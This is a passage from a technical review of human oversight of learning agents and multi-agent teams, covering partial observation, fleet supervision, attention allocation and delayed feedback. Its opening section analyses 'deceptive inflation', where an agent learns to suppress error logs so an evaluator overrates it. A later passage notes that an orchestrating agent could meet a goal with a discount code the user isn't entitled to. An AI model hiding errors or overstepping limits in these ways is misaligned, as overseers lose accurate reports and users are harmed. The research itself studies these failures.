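G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) · G(τ′)

The sum runs over all possible courses of events τ′. If her view depends only on the state, with no random noise, the standard method learns G_obs instead of G, even with unlimited comparisons. The agent then trains to make its behaviour look good to her.

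She overestimates an episode if G_obs exceeds G, and underestimates it if G exceeds G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy increases the average overestimation and also has a higher average apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy reduces the average underestimation but has a lower average true return.

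They prove that a policy that looks best but is not optimal shows at least one of these failures relative to an optimal policy that does not look best. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Both failures can occur in a simple installation task. An agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then stop or try to install CUDA. A successful installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the total for a failure to −5 because the judge dislikes hidden errors. If the log shows only the driver, she does not know whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The table gives the average returns for two combinations of the chance of success and her suspicion, which is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure:

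| | True return: success 50%, suspicion 50% | Apparent return | True return: success 10%, suspicion 90% | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop after the driver** | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| **Install CUDA and log errors** | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Install CUDA and hide errors** | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors. The judge values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, above the −4 of a visible failure. The judge therefore rates hiding errors highest, at 4.5, although honest logging is actually better. The judge overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 on average, so the policy shows deceptive inflation.

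Making the judge more suspicious removes the incentive to hide errors but can create a different problem. In the second case, installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But the judge would mistake the missing log output for a hidden failure and underestimate that policy by 5.4. The agent therefore attempts the installation anyway and logs everything. It gives up 3.5 points to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

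### What a model of the judge's beliefs can repair

If designers knew B, they could search for returns that explain the judge's answers given what she believed at the time. Lang and colleagues tested this in four cases where the standard method had failed, including the two above. Taking her beliefs into account led to the best policy in three. They simulated the judge and gave the algorithm her exact beliefs.

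The exception was the first case in the table, in which the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the human considers both explanations equally likely. Adding 10 to the value of a success with errors suppressed and subtracting 10 from the value of a success with normal logging leaves her average, and therefore all her answers, unchanged. No number of comparisons can rule out this change, even though it makes hiding errors look much more valuable.

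Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the set of all changes to the return that cancel out in this way. When B is known, unlimited comparisons determine the return except for this ambiguity and a harmless constant. Under their theory, the second case in the table also has ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. Their other example, which involves a different software package, has no ambiguity, so the comparisons determine the return.

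When there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. This helps only if designers can describe a judge's beliefs fairly accurately. Beliefs differ from person to person, and in a complex environment nobody has probabilities for every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the judge's expectations about the features that affect the reward instead. They also suggest letting the judge question the agent, or combining judgements based on partial views with some that use full views but take more effort.

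### What several agents add

What follows for a team is inference from these two-player models, not something the papers have proved or tested.

Some single-agent results probably extend easily to teams. If the human sees everything relevant that any agent sees, and can allow or block each action separately, it should be optimal for all the agents to wait for the human's decision. The result for an agent that knows everything relevant the human knows does not extend in the same way. A single agent with that knowledge can decide alone, but in a team it may lack information that another agent has, so there may be nobody to whom the others can safely leave the decision.

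The meaning of a request for review can also depend on the other agents. Suppose agents a and b each prepare half of a software change, and each half is version 0 or 1 with equal probability. Installing both halves is worth 1 if the versions match and −2 if they do not. The human sees neither version, but each agent can flag its half for review. If each agent flags only version 1, the human installs the change only when she sees two flags or none, and the team earns the maximum average of 0.5.

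If the agents trained separately, one may flag version 1 and the other version 0. A human who assumed they shared a convention would then install exactly the mismatched halves, for an average of −1. If the conventions differ half the time, the overall average is −0.25, and she would do better to refuse every change. Each agent's flags are correct by its own convention, so watching one agent would not reveal the problem.

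Filters that work well separately may do harm together. Suppose the human must choose between two products, and each of two agents hides the one it rates lower. With only one agent, she would still see one product. If the two agents base their ratings on unrelated information, they disagree half the time, and when they disagree they hide both products. To interpret what she does see, she would need to know both agents' policies. If the agents are still learning, she would also need to know how each responds to changes in the other.

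Feedback also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a judge thinks each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of hiding an error. She should put the probability of at least one hidden error at about 40 per cent if she thinks the agents behave independently, but at only 5 per cent if she thinks they always hide errors together. A model of her beliefs must therefore include how she thinks the agents' behaviour is related. Uncertainty about which agent did what can also affect credit assignment. If she sees that a fault has disappeared and thinks agents a and b are equally likely to have repaired it, adding 5 to the return when a made the repair and subtracting 5 when b did would not change her answers, but it would change which agent training encourages to make repairs.

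If the agents share all their observations with one another, the team resembles a single agent with a lot of private information, and the two-player results become a better guide. But the human still sees no more than before. If one lead agent reports for ten agents with ten possible observations each, it needs 10 billion different messages to pass on everything, one for each combination of observations. A status light with two colours can send only two. When the channel is narrow, the best plan may be to ask the human about fewer actions.

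## One person's attention divided among many agents

A person can attend to only a few agents at a time, even if she could see everything they see. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents change the central problem of oversight from giving commands to allocating attention. Some methods limit the person's effort in advance, as M3HF did by allowing at most five rounds of comments. When many agents run at once, someone or something must also decide which one she attends to next.

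### How many robots one operator can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can serve. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, credit the term to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. A simple estimate needs only the time a robot can work alone and the time each service takes:

fan-out = (time alone / service time) + 1

The 1 stands for the robot she is serving. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten, because she can help each robot in turn and return to the first just as it needs her again.

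Real robots don't need help on such a regular schedule. Suppose that both times vary randomly around these averages, following exponential distributions, and that she serves the robots in the order they stop. With ten robots, each then waits about two minutes for her on average, and only 7.5 are working at any moment on average instead of nine. To keep the average wait under a minute, she can supervise at most seven.

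Switching reduces the number further. If she needs half a minute to work out what the next robot was doing, every service takes 1.5 minutes:

| | Regular timing | Random timing, average wait under a minute |
|---|---|---|
| **No switching time** | 10 | 7 |
| **Half a minute to switch** | 7 | 4 |

Switching takes longest when the operator has to walk. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) considers farm robots that a supervisor must free by hand when they get stuck behind fallen plants. Each rescue changes her distance from all the other robots, so always going to the robot that would gain most can be a poor plan. Ji and colleagues instead look for the best route, weighing the extra distance each robot is expected to travel with help against the supervisor's travelling time.

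There are nearly ten million possible routes among ten stuck robots, and the distances change while the other robots move. The method therefore treats the current situation as fixed, finds the best route for it, and recalculates as the situation changes. On a simulated farm, this reduced the time to finish the work and the supervisor's working time compared with simpler methods.

### Interactive fleet learning

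Fan-out treats the robots' abilities as fixed. In interactive fleet learning, which Hoque and colleagues introduced, robots also learn from the help they get, so how people divide their attention now affects how much help the robots need later. N robots work on separate copies of the same task, and M people, far fewer than N, help them remotely. Each robot has its own Markov decision process, but all the robots share one policy, π. A person can steer a robot, which produces an example for training π, or reset a robot that has failed, such as one that has fallen over.

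An allocation policy, ω, assigns people to robots at every step:

ω : (sₜ, πₜ, αₜ₋₁, xₜ) → αₜ

Here sₜ contains the states of all the robots, and xₜ holds other information, such as how long a person has been helping. The allocation αₜ is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each robot and a column for each person. Each row and each column contains at most one 1, so each person helps at most one robot and each robot has at most one helper.

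The aim is to maximise the expected return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Human time increases by one unit for every step that one person spends helping. Adding 1 to human time prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score depend on the unit of time. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks with 2,000 steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 5,000/2,001, or about 0.25. A fleet that got no help and completed five tasks would score 0.5. If time is measured in hundreds of steps, as in the experiments of Hoque and colleagues, the first fleet scores about 24 and the second still scores 0.5. The measure counts accidents only if they reduce the reward or use up human time, so Hoque and colleagues mention minimising failures as another possible aim where safety is critical.

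### The Fleet-DAgger experiments

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation methods that give each robot a priority score and send free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents her from constantly switching. The version that Hoque and colleagues propose puts failed robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots at risk of failing. During an initial period, though, it leaves failed robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating the task instead of resetting robots that would soon fail again.

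In simulation, 100 robots shared ten supervisors for 10,000 steps on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The proposed method completed more tasks than the alternatives throughout, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. One alternative allocated about the same amount of help at random, so the amount of help alone doesn't explain the advantage. The margin was smaller in the cube task, where robots often dropped the cube again after a reset.

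The simulated supervisors were programs, but Hoque and colleagues also ran a test with two people and four robot arms that pushed a block to a target. The advantage there was small. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. The policy then appears uncertain even when any of its likely choices would be fine, which triggers unnecessary requests for help.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of supervisors who act differently in the same situation. If one steers above an obstacle and another steers below it, a policy that averages their actions heads straight for the obstacle. IIFL instead gives both actions a high probability. It measures uncertainty by how much two separately trained models differ in the probabilities they assign across all actions. In a simulated stacking task with four different expert policies as supervisors,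 its return on human effort was 7.84, compared with 2.30 for the earlier fleet method.

Both studies assume that supervisors can switch between robots without delay. Hoque and colleagues also assume that supervisors always understand the situation and that the robots do not need to coordinate. A team whose members adapt to one another, as in a Markov game, would violate that last assumption.

### Why scoring each agent separately can fail

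The theory of restless bandits offers a more principled way to score robots. Each robot is a small Markov decision process with two actions, "attend" and "leave alone". Its state can change under either action, hence "restless". If aᵢ is 1 when someone attends to robot i and 0 otherwise, the problem is to maximise the robots' total expected return subject to

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ M

at every step. With ten states per robot, 20 robots have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many to list. The Whittle index avoids the joint problem by considering one robot at a time. Imagine that the operator earns a payment for every step in which she leaves a robot alone. The index is the payment at which she would be equally willing to attend to it or leave it. She then attends to the M robots with the highest indices. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions for using this rule with robot fleets in 2022, as Wang,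 Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, report.

Wang and colleagues show that no such ranking is always best when agents can sometimes proceed without the person's help. In their model, each agent has a task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records for the information, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. A central controller minimises the total cost of delays, searches, questions and answers.

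Consider three agents that have nothing left to do except find their missing information. One search settles whether the records contain it, and the person is always available:

| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 75% |
| **B** | 1 | 10% |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she starts with B. When C joins them, she should start with B, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for her. If she answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer, leaving her free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score based on each agent alone can give the right order in both cases.

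### Putting a price on attention

The full problem grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with smaller problems that a computer can solve exactly. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i with a person of its own, and let Vᵢⱼ be the lowest cost when tasks i and j share one person. The price of sharing her is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Suppose two agents cannot act until the overseer answers them, and she is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of reward for one agent and 1 for the other. She should answer the agent losing 4 first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, which loses 2 units of reward.

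The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates future cost by adding all the separate costs and pairwise prices. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the optimum and was 1.87 per cent above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29 per cent lower than that of searching once before asking. Compared with a version that ignored the prices, its cost was 2.3 per cent lower with four tasks and 12.1 per cent lower with 48, so the prices matter more as the queue for the person grows. Their benefit also depends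 on good estimates. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the version without prices did slightly better.

An agent sometimes does better by asking more questions. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it then needs the person half the time. If it has one unit of other work, it should ask at once and do that work while she answers, which raises the chance that it needs her to 75 per cent. In this model, the loss from asking a question depends on what else the agent could be doing and on which other agents are waiting, whereas the *Oversight Game* applies a fixed penalty to each request.

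Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on groups of four language-model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy cost on average 11.2 per cent less than the version without prices. That average comes from only ten groups and has a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, although the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4 per cent. A script that always answered correctly played the person, so the study tests how to schedule questions but not how a real person copes with them.

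### When requests collide

Suppose n agents each ask for help in a given step with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that two or more ask at once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no request and of exactly one. With p = 0.05:

| Agents | Average requests per step | Chance of two or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 1 | 26% |
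| **100** | 5 | 96% |

If the person can answer one request per step, 20 agents use all her capacity on average. She can't save unused capacity from quiet steps for busy ones, so a backlog builds up. With 100 agents, four requests per step go unanswered on average. Checking agents without waiting for requests doesn't solve the problem either. If she checks one of the 100 agents at random in each step, she oversees each agent only 1 per cent of the time, less than the 2 per cent needed to make asking worthwhile in the earlier Oversight Game calculation.

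Agents often fail together, which can make collisions rarer but makes the queues longer. In an extreme case, a shared fault makes all 20 agents ask in 5 per cent of steps, and nobody asks otherwise. Each agent asks as often as before, and the chance of a collision falls from 26 to 5 per cent. But every request now competes with 19 others instead of about one, and the last agent in the queue waits 19 steps. If a shared fault occurs in only one step in 100 and the remaining requests are independent, each request still competes with 4.4 others on average.

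Agents are likely to share faults. The robots in Fleet-DAgger follow one policy, so a situation missing from its training can confuse all of them. Wang and colleagues assume that searches succeed or fail independently, but if the agents use the same database and it goes down, they will all ask the person for help at once. In a team whose members adapt to one another, one agent's mistake can also put the others in situations they have never encountered. A shared cause sometimes helps, because one answer may serve every agent, but the system has to detect that 20 requests are the same question.

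### An advising agent between the person and the team

One response is to add an agent that helps the person decide where to look. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for an operator who searches for missing people with six simulated drones. The drones' image recognition makes many mistakes, so the operator must confirm every suspected find. She also deals with malfunctions and sets the drones' altitude and the confidence threshold for alerts.

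The advising agent predicts the long-term effect of each available action and recommends up to three, which the operator can ignore. To train its predictions, Barr and colleagues recorded operators at work and generated about 1,000 additional missions by slightly varying the operators' actions. The simulated operators matched the real ones in speed and error rates. This approach avoids the assumption, made in earlier work on ground robots, that the robots never need human help.

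Forty people took part, in two groups. The second group flew two 20-minute missions with advice and two without. With advice, they found 20 per cent more targets (p = .04) and searched 26 per cent more of the area (p = .002), both in one-sided tests. Afterwards, participants estimated that they could manage 7.54 drones with the advising agent and 6.83 without it (p = .039, one-sided). Everyone flew six drones, so the study did not test these estimates of fan-out. Barr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even experienced operators struggled with three drones in complex settings.

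Advice did not significantly reduce operators' workload scores on a standard questionnaire, which were 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. Operators also adjusted the search settings three times as often when they had advice. The advice therefore seems to have improved how they used their attention more than it reduced how much attention they needed.

Such an adviser can also miss problems because, as Barr and colleagues note, the operator may know things from intelligence messages or the map that the adviser cannot use. In their interface, the operator could still see the drones' alerts, so she could notice a problem that the adviser had ranked too low. A layer that replaces those alerts with a summary removes that safeguard.

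*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) goes further in this direction. An orchestrating agent divides the user's request into goals, assigns them to other agents and reports progress on each goal. By default, the interface hides which agent does what, but the user can open these details. Zhou argues that people should not have to see the individual steps once an agent has reached its goal. Hiding the steps saves attention, but it makes misconduct easy to miss. For example, an agent told to buy a plane ticket for under $400 could meet that goal by using a discount code the user isn't entitled to.

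A summary can also make different problems look alike. OrchVis calculates a score from the share of hard requirements met plus λ times the share of soft ones. Suppose there are ten of each and λ is 0.5. A plan that breaks only one hard requirement scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and a plan that misses only two soft ones scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. OrchVis avoids this confusion by also reporting whether each goal has been achieved, but that report can only cover requirements that someone wrote down. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users. A mistake by the orchestrating agent may also affect what the person learns about every agent below it.

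### Steering the team through one agent

The other response is to guide one agent and let the rest adapt to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask when this can work. They represent the team with a multi-agent influence diagram, whose nodes are decisions, chance events and rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Other arrows show what an event or a reward depends on.

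From this diagram they derive a relevance graph, which contains only the decisions. It has an arrow from b's decision to a's if a cannot work out its best choice without knowing b's policy. In the matching game, arrows run both ways because each agent needs to know the other's policy. When the graph has a cycle like this, no agent in the cycle can settle its policy first, and agents that learn separately are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. If the graph has no cycle, each agent can settle its policy once the agents it depends on have settled theirs.

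Targeted intervention aims to break the cycle by guiding only one agent. That agent receives a guidance signal and an additional reward for a desired behaviour, while the others keep the original team reward. Suppose agent a gets a bonus of 0.1 for choosing 0 in the matching game. If b is equally likely to choose either number, a's expected reward is now 0.6 for choosing 0 and 0.5 for choosing 1. So a starts to favour 0, and b then learns to match it without being guided.

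However, a small bonus is much better at establishing a convention than at changing one, because it does not remove the other equilibrium. If both agents have already settled on 1, agent a would lose 1 and gain only 0.1 by switching to 0. Only a bonus above 1 would make agent a choose 0 regardless of what agent b does, and it would then do so even when that ruined the team's result.

Liu and colleagues measure success by how much an intervention raises the probability that the team reaches both its original goal and the desired behaviour. For example, if success means settling on 0, and the agents do so half the time without guidance and 90 per cent of the time with it, the effect is 0.4. They prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, some intervention achieves the largest possible effect, but the proof does not establish how large that effect is or which agent to guide.

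A small additional network turns the guidance and the agent's observations into an input for the agent's learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation game and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The desired behaviour in Hanabi was a convention that human players use to keep the valuable fives from being discarded. With one guided agent, independent learners did about as well as centrally trained teams, and sometimes better in Hanabi. The additional reward alone also produced the desired behaviour, but the team did worse at its main task without the network.

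Teams did about equally well at the main task whether one or all of their agents received guidance, but they often failed to adopt the desired behaviour when every agent was guided. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to give several agents goals that don't conflict.

These results depend on the other agents adapting to the one that receives guidance. In a fleet of independent robots, steering one would not change what the others do unless they also learned from its data. Mistaken guidance could spread through an adaptive team just as good guidance does. Liu and colleagues also assume that the designers know how the agents' decisions depend on one another, and they picked the guided agent in advance instead of testing which choice works best. The guidance was a reward calculated by a program, so the experiments do not measure how much attention a person would need to provide it.

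## Feedback and interventions that arrive late

A busy operator answers late because other agents are ahead in the queue, but even a person with one team to watch needs time to see, decide and respond. Suppose an operator supervises three delivery robots over a video link. The picture is two seconds old, her stop command takes another second to reach a robot, and her verdict on the manoeuvre reaches the learning algorithm ten seconds later. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard classification that separates observation, action and reward delays. Applied to a human overseer, each one alters a different part of the Markov game:

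| Delay | What happens | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| **She sees late** | At time t she sees the state from time t − k | Her observation function |
| **Her command takes effect late** | A command she gives at time t acts at time t + k | The transition function |
| **Her evaluation arrives late** | The learner gets the reward for step t at time t + d | When the learner receives the reward, but not its size |

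A late evaluation affects only learning, so it does not harm a team that has finished training. Late observations and commands affect trained teams as well.

The delay in what the operator sees and the delay before her command takes effect add up. Suppose a hazard lies on one of two paths and moves to the other with probability 0.1 at every step, and the operator closes the path where she sees it. With no delay, she always closes the right path. If her picture is three steps old and her command takes two steps to arrive, she closes the right path 66 per cent of the time, the same as with a five-step-old picture and an immediate command.

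Sintes and colleagues prove a general version of this for Dec-POMDPs. Under either delay, a player choosing the action that takes effect at time t knows its own observations up to t − k and its own actions up to t − 1. Both delays therefore allow the same joint policies and the same best result. The proof assumes that delayed actions always remain possible and take effect in order, and that each player follows its own policy without regard to clock time. It also assumes that nobody sees another player's pending actions and that both cases start with the same information. A control room where everyone can read the operator's queued orders would violate the assumption about pending actions.

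In experiments by Sintes and colleagues, which used simulated delays and no people, standard algorithms had more trouble learning with late actions than with late observations, partly because they credited rewards to the wrong actions. Training a team with late observations and then running it with late actions avoided the problem in a simulated task where walking robots carry a load together.

### Commands that are still on their way

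A delay breaks the Markov property assumed so far, because the action that takes effect now is one that the agent chose earlier. Suppose a car is ten metres from a junction and its controller chooses "brake". The car slows down at once if the command already waiting to take effect is also "brake", but it first speeds up if that command is "accelerate". The state and the new choice are the same in both cases, but the next state differs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, warn that ignoring the delay can lead to arbitrarily poor policies.

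Their Delay-Aware Markov Game restores the property by making the pending actions part of the state. If agent i's actions take effect kᵢ steps late, the new state space is

S × A₁^k₁ × … × A_N^k_N

At every step, the environment carries out each agent's oldest pending action, moves the others forward and adds the new choices to the end of the queues. The next state depends only on the enlarged state and the new choices. Chen and colleagues prove that policies acting without delay in the enlarged game produce the same probabilities of states and rewards as they would in the original game with delays. Any method for ordinary Markov games therefore applies to the enlarged game.

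The enlarged state also works for a single agent whose observations arrive late, but *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) assumes that the reward arrives together with the late observation. A reward that arrived earlier would give the agent information about a state it had not yet seen, and so could a quick "good" from an operator with a better view.

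The method can multiply the number of states by the number of possible queues. With five actions and a delay of four steps, each agent has 5⁴ = 625 possible queues. Three agents have 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations of queues, so a task with 1,000 states could grow to about 244 billion states. If an operator can also send each agent one of five commands, which also arrive four steps late, the factor becomes 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

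Chen and colleagues reduce the burden by using centralised training for decentralised execution. The value estimate used in training depends on every agent's queue, but each agent's policy receives only its own observation and queue. During execution, a car's policy therefore doesn't receive another car's queued decision to brake.

In one experiment, three simulated predators chased a faster prey that had trained with neither a central value estimate nor its queue of pending actions. The same delay applied to the predators and the prey:

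| What the predators trained with | Touches per episode, 0.2-second delay | Touches per episode, 0.6-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| **Central value estimate** | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| **Queue of pending actions** | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| **Both** | 17.0 | 19.2 |

Central training helped more with short delays, and knowledge of the queue helped more with long ones. In another test, with delays under 0.2 seconds, agents that ignored the delay did slightly better, because accounting for it made the state larger and learning harder.

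Chen and colleagues also simulated four cars turning left at a junction without traffic lights. They estimate that sensors, brakes and engines together delay a real car's response by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 8 metres during the longer delay. With that delay, agents that didn't account for it succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, while agents that could observe which of their actions were still pending learned to cross without crashing. All these delays were simulated and constant. A human overseer's reaction time varies, and an agent usually can't observe a command she has sent until it arrives.

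### One "bad" and fifteen possible targets

Evaluations raise a different problem, because the learner has to work out which past action a late signal refers to. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied this for one agent and listed five properties of human feedback that earlier experiments had often left out. Feedback is often binary ("good" or "bad"), arrives after a varying delay, and sometimes doesn't arrive at all. The person giving it may leave before training ends, and may react naturally, for example with a smile, which a machine can misread.

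DQN-TAMER trains two neural networks. One estimates Q(s, a) from the ordinary reward, and the other, H(s, a), predicts the person's feedback. When a signal f arrives, which is +1 or −1, the method applies it to a whole window of recent steps by reducing

Σ (H(s, a) − f)²

The sum runs over the states and actions in the window, so a single "bad" lowers the estimates for all of them, including those that did not cause it. Over many signals, H(s, a) approaches the average feedback that followed action a in state s, so actions that often precede a "bad" end up with low estimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a). Both weights start at 1, but α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. The person's feedback therefore guides early exploration, and the agent's choices gradually come to depend mainly on the ordinary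 reward.

The main experiments used a maze and a simulated taxi. A program gave feedback in place of the person, approving each move that brought the agent closer to its goal and disapproving of the others. The feedback came immediately in 30 per cent of cases, one step late in 60 per cent and two steps late in 10 per cent. The learner wasn't given these proportions and treated the three timings as equally likely.

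In the maze, adding the feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate but not when it was delayed. DQN-TAMER did better than this method and better than learning from the feedback or the reward alone. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, an agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the reward.

Arakawa and colleagues also tested their method with a real person, who used facial expressions to train a small robot car in a physical maze. The software confused approval and disapproval about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned its way through the maze. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the method helped, and it did not measure how long the person took to react.

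With a team, late feedback could refer to any of several agents as well as any of several steps. If a "bad" may refer to any of the last five steps and any of three agents, it has 5 × 3 = 15 possible targets. A learner that applies it to all of them penalizes 14 actions that the feedback wasn't meant for, along with the one that it was.

To estimate how much this slows learning, suppose each signal is equally likely to refer to any target, and the other actions are good or bad at random. With one agent and a five-step window, a good action is followed by an average signal of +1/5 and a bad one by −1/5, a difference of 0.4. With three agents, the averages are +1/15 and −1/15, and the difference falls to 0.13. The number of signals needed to distinguish a difference from noise grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the judge must give about nine times as many signals, even though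 each one now updates all three agents.

More feedback signals help only if the actions that did not prompt them vary from one signal to the next. Suppose agent b always hands over a plate just before agent a drops it. Every "bad" given for the dropped plate then also counts against the handover, and the estimates for both actions fall together. Comments that name an agent, as in M3HF, reduce the possible targets from 15 to five.

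### What theory guarantees for one learner

Theorists measure the harm from delay by regret, which is how far a learner's total result falls short of what the best fixed policy in hindsight would have achieved. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies one agent over K episodes. The transitions stay the same, but the costs, which are used in place of rewards, may change arbitrarily between episodes. The feedback on episode k arrives dₖ episodes late, and D is the sum of these delays.

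If the feedback reveals what every action would have cost, the regret grows in proportion to

√(K + D)

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the task. No method can do much better. With 10,000 episodes and a delay of three episodes each, K + D is 40,000, so the regret is about twice as large as without delay. The average regret per episode still falls towards zero as training continues. If the agent learns only the costs of the actions it took, the guarantee weakens to (K + D)^(2/3), unless the costs are random draws from a fixed distribution, in which case the square root returns.

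The theorem allows delays of any length, but the costs and delays must be set before training starts. It therefore doesn't cover a judge who takes longer over confusing behaviour or changes her standards in response to what she sees. Lancewicki and colleagues distinguish late feedback, which their algorithm handles efficiently, from a late view of the state, where the computation needed for planning can grow exponentially with the delay.

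One version of their result assumes that only the costs arrive late and that the agent sees its own path through the task immediately. This assumption suits a human judge, since the agents' logs can be available before she gives her verdict. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) makes the same assumption and leaves delayed information about the path to future work.

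### Extending the guarantee to Markov games

*A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extends such guarantees to Markov games by converting methods designed for immediate feedback to handle delays. The original method must work in batches, deciding at the start of each batch which policies to run. When feedback is late, the players keep running those policies until enough has arrived, then start the next batch.

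Let H be the number of steps in an episode, N_b the number of batches and E[τ] the average delay in episodes. Then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + H · N_b · (E[τ] + C)

where C depends on how much the delays vary. Each batch adds roughly one delay's worth of waiting, and each episode of waiting can lose at most H. With ten steps per episode, 20 batches and an average delay of 50 episodes, the added regret is at most 10,000, leaving C aside. This is 1 per cent of the million points that a player could earn in 100,000 episodes. With 2,000 batches, the bound would allow the loss of the full million.

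The formula assumes that delays are drawn independently from one distribution and that very long delays are rare. A second version drops the second assumption and uses only the time within which a chosen share of the feedback, say 90 per cent, arrives. It could therefore cover a judge who never responds to some episodes, provided that she misses episodes at random.

The players must also observe the full state. For games with more than two players, the guarantee concerns coarse correlated equilibria, which may be poor outcomes for a team. It also needs many batches. With three agents, ten steps and 100 states, the bound is about 35,000 batches for 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants. If the delay averages 50 episodes, the waiting term would be more than 17 times the total reward a player could earn, so the guarantee becomes useful only with far more training.

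### How a small delay can prevent convergence

Delay can do more than slow learning when the players learn from one another. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) shows this in Matching Pennies, the competitive version of the matching game, in which one player wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, each player chooses either number with equal probability.

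They study "optimistic" learners, which add up all past rewards and count the latest one again as a forecast of the next. When all players learn this way without delay, their combined regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. In zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, their policies also converge to an equilibrium. If the feedback is m rounds old, the forecast is out of date, and each player responds to a policy that the other has since changed.

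Let n be the number of times the learner counts the latest available reward again, and let η be a small learning rate. In every round, the distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by about

exp[4η²(m − n + ½)]

An optimistic learner has n = 1. Without delay, the exponent is negative, so the players spiral towards the equilibrium. A one-round delay makes the exponent positive, so they spiral away. If η is 0.05, then over 1,000 rounds their distance from the equilibrium falls below 1 per cent of its starting value without delay, but grows more than a hundredfold with the delay. The delay also makes their combined regret grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

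The proof lets the players' strategies be any numbers, not just probabilities. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ordinary probabilities. They prove the harm only for this one game, so a small delay can ruin convergence but does not necessarily do so in every game.

Their remedy for a delay of m rounds, extra prediction, is to count the latest available reward m + 1 times. The delay adds m to the exponent and extra prediction subtracts m + 1, so the exponent becomes negative again. However, the learning rate must be (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 times smaller, and the upper bound on the combined regret is larger by the same factor, which is 66 for a delay of ten rounds. In a simulation with a delay of 30 rounds, even counting the latest reward 35 times failed because the learning rate was still too high.

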